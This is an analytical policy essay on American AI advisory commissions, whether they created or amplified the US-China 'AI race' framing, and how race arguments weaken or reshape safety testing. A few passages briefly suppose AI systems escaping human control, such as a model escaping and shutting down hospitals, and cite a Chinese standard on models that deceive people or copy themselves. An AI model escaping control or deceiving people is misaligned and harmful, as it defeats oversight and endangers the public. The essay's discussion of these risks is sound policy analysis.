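The contrast between the two earlier commissions suggests that the law should require appointments to be split evenly between the parties. Baird's plan to include committee leaders is riskier. The 2010 debt commission, made up mostly of legislators, split over its final proposals. Wright reports that Lee Hamilton, vice chair of the 9/11 Commission, has argued that legislators lack the time for such work. But the four legislators on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission helped get its proposals into law, so a few seats for legislators would probably be enough.

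An AI commission would also find it hard to reach unanimity. The 9/11 commissioners disagreed about blame, but they could establish what had happened. Members of an AI commission would have to agree about harms that mostly haven't happened yet, and some of them would represent companies whose products were under discussion. They might agree only by leaving out the hardest questions, as the EU's expert group did when it removed the term "red lines" from its guidelines.

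Subpoena power, which Baird doesn't mention, would help a commission establish the facts. Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, including unpublished test results and accident records. The chairman of the financial crisis commission said the credit rating company Moody's began producing documents only after it received a subpoena.

### The objection that a commission would delay action

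Congress already had AI bills to consider when Baird wrote. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on one, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A commission would give congressional leaders a respectable reason to put off all of these bills, and public concern might fade before it reported. Politicians have often appointed commissions to get this kind of delay.

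Baird anticipated the objection that a commission would delay action. She wanted Congress to require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, and to leave the wider framework to the commission. She also described Congress and the president as far from consensus, so a commission may have had little progress to delay. Congress can still act while a commission is working, as it did with the Dodd-Frank Act.

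Her reply works if Congress passes the urgent measures in the same law that creates the commission. If it creates only the commission, the critics are probably right. The bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump already has his own group working on the subject. That group is due to report before any new commission could, so Congress may start from the administration's plan, much as it did with the Treasury's plan in 2009.

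### What is already on the shelf

If an AI disaster happened before a new panel could report, Congress would have to use recommendations that commissions had already made. The two that gave Congress the most advice, NSCAI and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, mostly proposed ways to compete with China. NSCAI's proposals are among the easiest to use because the commissioners attached draft laws and a table of costs. Its advice on testing is still relevant, but it mainly concerns AI that government agencies use and barely covers models that private companies train.

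Most of the safety proposals come from other sources, such as the EU's requirements, the UN advisory body's report and California's working group, which all dealt mainly with governing AI. The National AI Advisory Committee also made recommendations on reporting AI incidents. California's material is the most useful to Congress because the state has already turned some of its working group's advice into a law, SB 53. A committee aide could copy the law's rules on incident reports and safety frameworks, and take the wording on outside audits from the provision that legislators cut from the bill.

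Across all six bodies, safety proposals are at least as common as race proposals, but those written for Congress focus more on the race. Congress's choice among them would probably depend on the disaster. If an American company's model escaped and shut down hospitals, legislators would look for rules on testing, audits and incident reports. If Chinese hackers used AI to cut off electricity, they would find proposals for export controls and restrictions on Chinese technology ready to use, and might not consult the California report at all.

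The science council's study could soon add something newer on "model control and accountability", the third risk on its list. The older federal reports are least useful on that subject.

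## Whether commissions create the race framing or repeat it

Most of the AI proposals that commissions have written for Congress concern competition with China, and so does much of what American politicians say about the technology. When President Donald Trump called off the signing of an AI order on 21 May 2026, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Fortune's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Politicians may have learned to see AI as a race from commissions, or commissions may have learned it from the politicians who wrote their mandates and chose their members.

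### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A commission originates the race framing if its members introduce it to politics. It amplifies the framing if some people already hold it and the commission's work persuades many more, or makes the idea more respectable. It records the framing if its report mainly states what its sponsors already thought. The table shows what we would expect to see in each case.

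| Evidence | Originates | Amplifies | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Race language appears in a commission's work first | It exists earlier but spreads much faster after a report | Officials use it before they appoint the commission, and about as often afterwards |
| Wording | Laws and speeches repeat phrases the commission coined | Laws and speeches repeat phrases the commission made popular | The commission repeats its sponsors' phrases |
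| Citations | Officials credit the commission with the idea | Officials cite it to persuade people who disagree | Officials cite it to support decisions they have already made |
| Officials' testimony | They remember learning of the race from the commission | They remember that the report made the idea easier to sell | They remember choosing members who agreed with them |

Race language is hard to trace because nearly everyone uses the same few words. A senator who promises to "win the race" may have read a commission's report, a company's advertisement or neither. Unusual phrases are easier to trace. Commissions may also create the race framing for some audiences and repeat it for others. The armed services committees may learn nothing new from a report that still convinces a legislator who has never thought about AI.

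### The race before NSCAI

The Pentagon was worried about China's technology well before Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in August 2018. In 2014 the Pentagon began looking for technologies that would preserve its military lead over China and Russia. By 2016 Bob Work, later NSCAI's vice chair, was calling AI and autonomous systems the most important of these.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research by its author and three colleagues, dates American fears of losing an AI race to China's AI plan of July 2017. That plan described AI as a new focus of international competition, so Americans did not invent the idea of a contest. But China was partly responding to the United States, where the Obama White House had published an AI research plan in October 2016. The American plan noted that Chinese researchers were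 publishing more papers than Americans on deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

One commission, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), held a hearing on China's advances in computing, robotics and biotechnology in March 2017, four months before the Chinese plan. Its annual report that November had a chapter on China's "pursuit of dominance" in those fields. This is the best evidence that a commission helped create the race framing, but the hearing and the chapter both covered more than AI, and Work had been making a similar argument in public for more than a year.

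Others were also describing AI as a race by then. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, who later chaired NSCAI, told a Washington conference that China would catch up in AI by 2020 and dominate the industry by 2030. In January 2018 the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy ranked competition with China and Russia above terrorism and listed AI among the technologies for winning future wars. That April, the Congressional Research Service told legislators that China was a leading competitor in military AI. The same month Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, warned senators that restricting American work on features such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

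NSCAI did not originate the race framing. Its mandate already reflected that framing, and its two leaders had publicly taken the same view before Congress created the commission. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, attributes the framing largely to the "securitisation" of AI, meaning its treatment as a matter of national security. The paper points to state actors and policy pundits in general, not to any one panel.

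### What the commissions added

NSCAI could still have amplified the idea. The table gives the main later steps and their links to a commission.

| Date | Step | Link to a commission |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Trump orders agencies to maintain US leadership in AI; the Pentagon's AI strategy warns of Chinese and Russian military investment | None visible; NSCAI had not yet reported |
| March 2021 | NSCAI publishes its final report | The commission's own text |
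| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China | Close to NSCAI's advice, but the policy began earlier and went further |
| November 2024 | The USCC calls for a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) | The commission's own text, which Congress did not adopt |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan | Same theme, no distinctive wording |
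| November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission | Same comparison with the Manhattan Project, which had earlier sources |

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the cover of the 2025 plan bears the words "Winning the Race". The plan's first line describes the United States as being in a race for "global dominance". NSCAI had earlier offered "a strategy for winning the AI era". The wording is obviously similar, but it is too common to prove that the plan took its framing from NSCAI.

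NSCAI's goal of keeping the United States two generations ahead in chips resembles the lead of "a couple of generations" that Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan described in 2022. But Sullivan called this a longstanding policy, so the commission probably took the idea from existing export policy.

The Manhattan Project comparison didn't originate with the USCC either. According to Transformer, the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this "was just being used as a sales pitch". The USCC made its own version of the argument in 2024.

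One unusual word from the NSCAI, "democratizing", seems to have spread to a later federal plan, though it has nothing to do with a race. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes Meredith Whittaker's observation that the commission proposed a national research infrastructure in the name of "democratizing" access to AI research. In January 2023, the federal task force that designed the infrastructure used the same word in the title of its plan. But the technology industry already used the word often, so the commission may not have been the source.

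Congress named NSCAI in two later laws, but neither cites the commission as proof that the country is in a race.

Officials' own accounts are the scarcest evidence. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China", which shows what the officials believed but not where that belief came from. Transformer argues that NSCAI's report had a lasting effect on policy and staffing, and cites a WIRED article that traced the 2022 export controls to a few people, including the NSCAI commissioner Jason Matheny, who had overlapped at the research centre CSET and the White House science office. But Matheny's work at CSET came before the commission, so the article is better evidence of the network's influence than of the commission's.

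Commissions may still plausibly have amplified the race framing. NSCAI's unanimous warning that China's progress "should concern all Americans" came from both parties' appointees, which made it more useful to a legislator than the same warning from a company. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though NSCAI had wanted a fivefold rise and the department had its own reasons to spend more.

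### The argument that Americans built the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, makes a stronger claim. He thinks the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance over the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this claim and largely accept it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The rest of his case is summed up in the title of his Wire China article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

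The argument rests on what each side has published and done. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Chinese company heads do talk about AGI, but Zhipu AI had raised only around $2 billion when Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

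Transformer describes American companies using China to justify very different requests. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement declaring that "America Must Win the AI War". OpenAI's advice to the White House on the 2025 plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls on chips to beat China, while Nvidia, which sells them, said America would win by sharing its technology with the world.

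A belief can be true even if a company profits from it, and some of these executives were probably sincere. Transformer also has interests. It discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which paid for much of the research on AGI risk that the article describes as shaping Biden's policy. Still, the demands conflict, and if the same race can justify both selling chips to China and refusing to, it isn't what decides the policy.

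A speaker in Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* called the race in America partly "a rationalization of policy". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, gave a good example when he said that DeepSeek's R1 model showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. R1 can't have been the reason for the revocation, because DeepSeek released it the same day Trump revoked the order, and Republicans had already promised the repeal in their 2024 platform.

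### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Leach's study gives a closer view of how the framing reached Congress. She examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote notes on the assumptions that witnesses and senators shared.

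Witnesses and senators repeatedly treated AI as enormously beneficial, as inevitable, and as a carrier of American values against foreign ones. Leach calls the last assumption "AI nationalism". William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, urged senators to weigh security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese developers would build the Communist Party's values into AI and wanted American AI to strengthen open societies. In several such cases, a company's representative raised the idea and a senator repeated a version of it.

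None of the witnesses had been an NSCAI commissioner, so by 2023 senators could hear about the race from industry without a commission's help, though some senators had surely heard the commission's version earlier. Altman and the other executives had an obvious reason to prefer "innovation" to strict rules, but many senators already shared that preference before the executives testified.

The study can't show how common race arguments were, because Leach selected representative passages and did not count them. She also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, which affects the share who came from industry. The hearings did not lead to a simple rejection of rules. In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in the same document that called for keeping the technology from China. They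 evidently saw no contradiction between the two aims, though Congress did not pass the proposal.

### China's competition is real

Supporters of the race framing have a good answer to these critics. China's government has put AI at the centre of its plans since 2017 and backs those plans with money. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), more than Congress provided in grants for American chip factories. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent" warfare as coming soon. The USCC reported in 2026 that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips.

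Chinese leaders also use the language of competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), which is highly critical of the race, quotes President Xi Jinping's 2018 call to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 Xi described AI as a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the Communist Party's newspaper that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition among major powers. These statements fit poorly with Rendall and colleagues' conclusion that only Washington appears to be spreading the idea of a race, unless that conclusion is limited to a race to superintelligence.

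Falling behind in AI could harm a country even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. Its armed forces might face better drones and cyberattacks, its companies might lose markets, and its allies might come to depend on a rival's software. The harm would be far greater under what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. In this view, once AI systems can do most AI research, the leader's systems improve themselves faster than anyone else's, so a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons that can disarm every rival cheaply. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself finds such a turning point plausible, though he doubts that China is rushing toward it.

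China's silence about AGI is only moderate evidence that the country isn't racing to build it, since its current policy of spreading AI through factories doesn't prevent a sprint later. But a sprint would require enormous numbers of chips, which are hard to hide and which China has had trouble buying.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that China is competing hard in AI, including for military use. It gives much less support to the claim that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. It also does not show that the United States must give up safeguards to stay ahead, although politicians often present all three claims as one.

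### Why every safeguard can look too expensive

Suppose an American company has a six-month lead over its Chinese rivals, and the government wants a month to test each new model. The company loses a month of sales if AI is an ordinary product, but if the first country to reach some threshold will dominate the rest, the test uses up a sixth of the lead that protects the United States. The same objection then applies to audits, incident reports and every other rule that takes time.

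This reasoning can justify skipping most tests. For example, if officials think that losing the race would be 1,000 times as bad as a serious AI accident, then a test that raises the chance of losing by one percentage point must prevent ten such accidents to be worthwhile, which few tests could do.

The calculation changes greatly if AI could also escape human control. Rendall and colleagues consider this the gravest of three dangers, the others being that the United States could lose the race it started and that the race could lead to war. If losing control of AI would be at least as bad as losing to China, a test that reduces the probability of losing control by more than one percentage point is worth the delay. The dominance doctrine omits this danger because it rests on the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it.

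Rendall and colleagues expect competitors to neglect this danger because unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI, so a developer that takes precautions falls behind. Rivals also keep secrets, which makes it harder for them to work together on safety and for outsiders to notice mistakes. Rendall and colleagues quote the 2025 paper that Schmidt co-wrote, which warned that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control. Their argument is based on theory and past arms races, and they do not test whether real officials reason this way.

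Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop its safeguards to win the AI race. For this belief to make sense, Abiri argues, a temporary gain in speed must produce a lasting lead, safeguards must slow developers significantly, and the security gained from winning must outweigh the dangers of careless development.

His best evidence concerns whether a lead would last. In one popular ranking based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. A chatbot ranking may hide larger gaps in harder work such as research or programming, and the figures predate most of the recent progress in AI agents. Even so, they cast doubt on the idea that a few months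 of deregulation will settle the contest.

Abiri is less convincing when he argues that good rules often help innovation. Much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, where companies had decades to adapt. Some AI rules, such as a required pause or a licence, are meant to slow developers down, and their supporters have to argue that the delay is worth it.

### What happened in actual policy debates

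The race argument has a mixed record in American policy. In 2024 opponents of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 argued on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but gave other reasons, and a year later he signed a milder law despite similar warnings. In Congress, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws also argued that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban failed.

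The argument has worked better with presidents. The Wire China reports that wanting to reach AGI before China was a significant motive for Biden's AI strategy, including his chip controls. Trump's advisers were more sceptical about AGI, but he also used competition with China to justify removing rules. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that when the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused because he saw AI leadership as a contest with China.

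In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told senators that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries, but he later joined those who wanted to slow down. By 2026 some of the people who had done most to spread the race framing were worried enough to ask for restraint. The president kept using the framing, which its originators no longer controlled.

The race framing may also weaken advocates of safety in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line about a race made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it describes how talk of a race could help create one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly argues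 that the contest has delayed an international framework for safe AI, though governments had other reasons to avoid binding rules.

### When rivalry brings safeguards

National security can also be a reason for testing. In October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. It directed the AI Safety Institute to test leading companies' models for dangerous capabilities before release, and intelligence agencies to help protect AI developers from foreign spies. Trump's 2025 plan, which emphasized dominance, also called for the government to evaluate advanced models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

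Companies have made the same connection. Abiri notes that Anthropic asked the White House in March 2025 to remove barriers to rapid AI use, but also to build "robust capabilities" for assessing powerful models. A state that fears a rival's use of a technology has good reason to learn what the technology can do and to stop the rival from stealing it.

The order that Trump put off in May 2026 is the most direct test of the two arguments. It would have set up a voluntary system for companies to share new models with the government before release. According to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), officials wanted it because they feared that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos, then unreleased, could threaten national security and the economy. Trump postponed it because of a different security fear, that of losing the lead.

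The race argument delayed the order and may have weakened it, but it did not prevent government testing. Less than two weeks after the postponement, Trump issued an order that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). China may not have been the only reason for the delay. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony, and PYMNTS relays reports that the president's allies and technology leaders had questioned parts of the text.

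Rivals can cooperate on safety too. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, found public warnings about AI escaping human control from experts in both countries. Under a Chinese technical standard, companies were to be cautious with models that could deceive people or copy themselves. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for such statements, so their findings don't show how widespread the concern was. But Washington and Beijing planned AI talks in September 2026, the same month that Trump rejected a slowdown, which suggests that governments can discuss shared dangers while they compete.

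Safeguards that come from rivalry mostly cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft of models. They do much less about discrimination, lost jobs or harm to consumers, and they rarely force a company to stop. Similarly, China's government dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, a change that Abiri and other scholars link to competition, but kept security assessments and political censorship. Race framing seems to displace the safeguards that a government sees as a burden on its own companies, and to leave or even strengthen those it sees as protecting the state.

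### What nobody has measured yet

Nearly all this research relies on quotations, and anyone who looks for quotations about a race will find them. Researchers could learn more about NSCAI's role by using software to find passages that its drafts and reports share with the bills, speeches and strategies of the following years. They would also need to include documents from before 2019 to avoid crediting the commission with phrases that were already common.

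A count of race language in congressional speeches could test whether the commission amplified the race framing. If it did, members who worked closely with the commission should have begun to use such language more often than similar members who did not. Interviews with the officials behind the export controls and the 2025 plan could also help, since Jordan Tama learned more about influence from asking officials than from comparing texts.

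Finding out whether the race framing displaces safety requires a different method. Researchers could show congressional aides a testing rule with or without a paragraph about China's progress and compare support for the two versions. A third version could present the test as a defence against Chinese spies. If it won more support than the other two, safety advocates would have a reason to use the race framing themselves.
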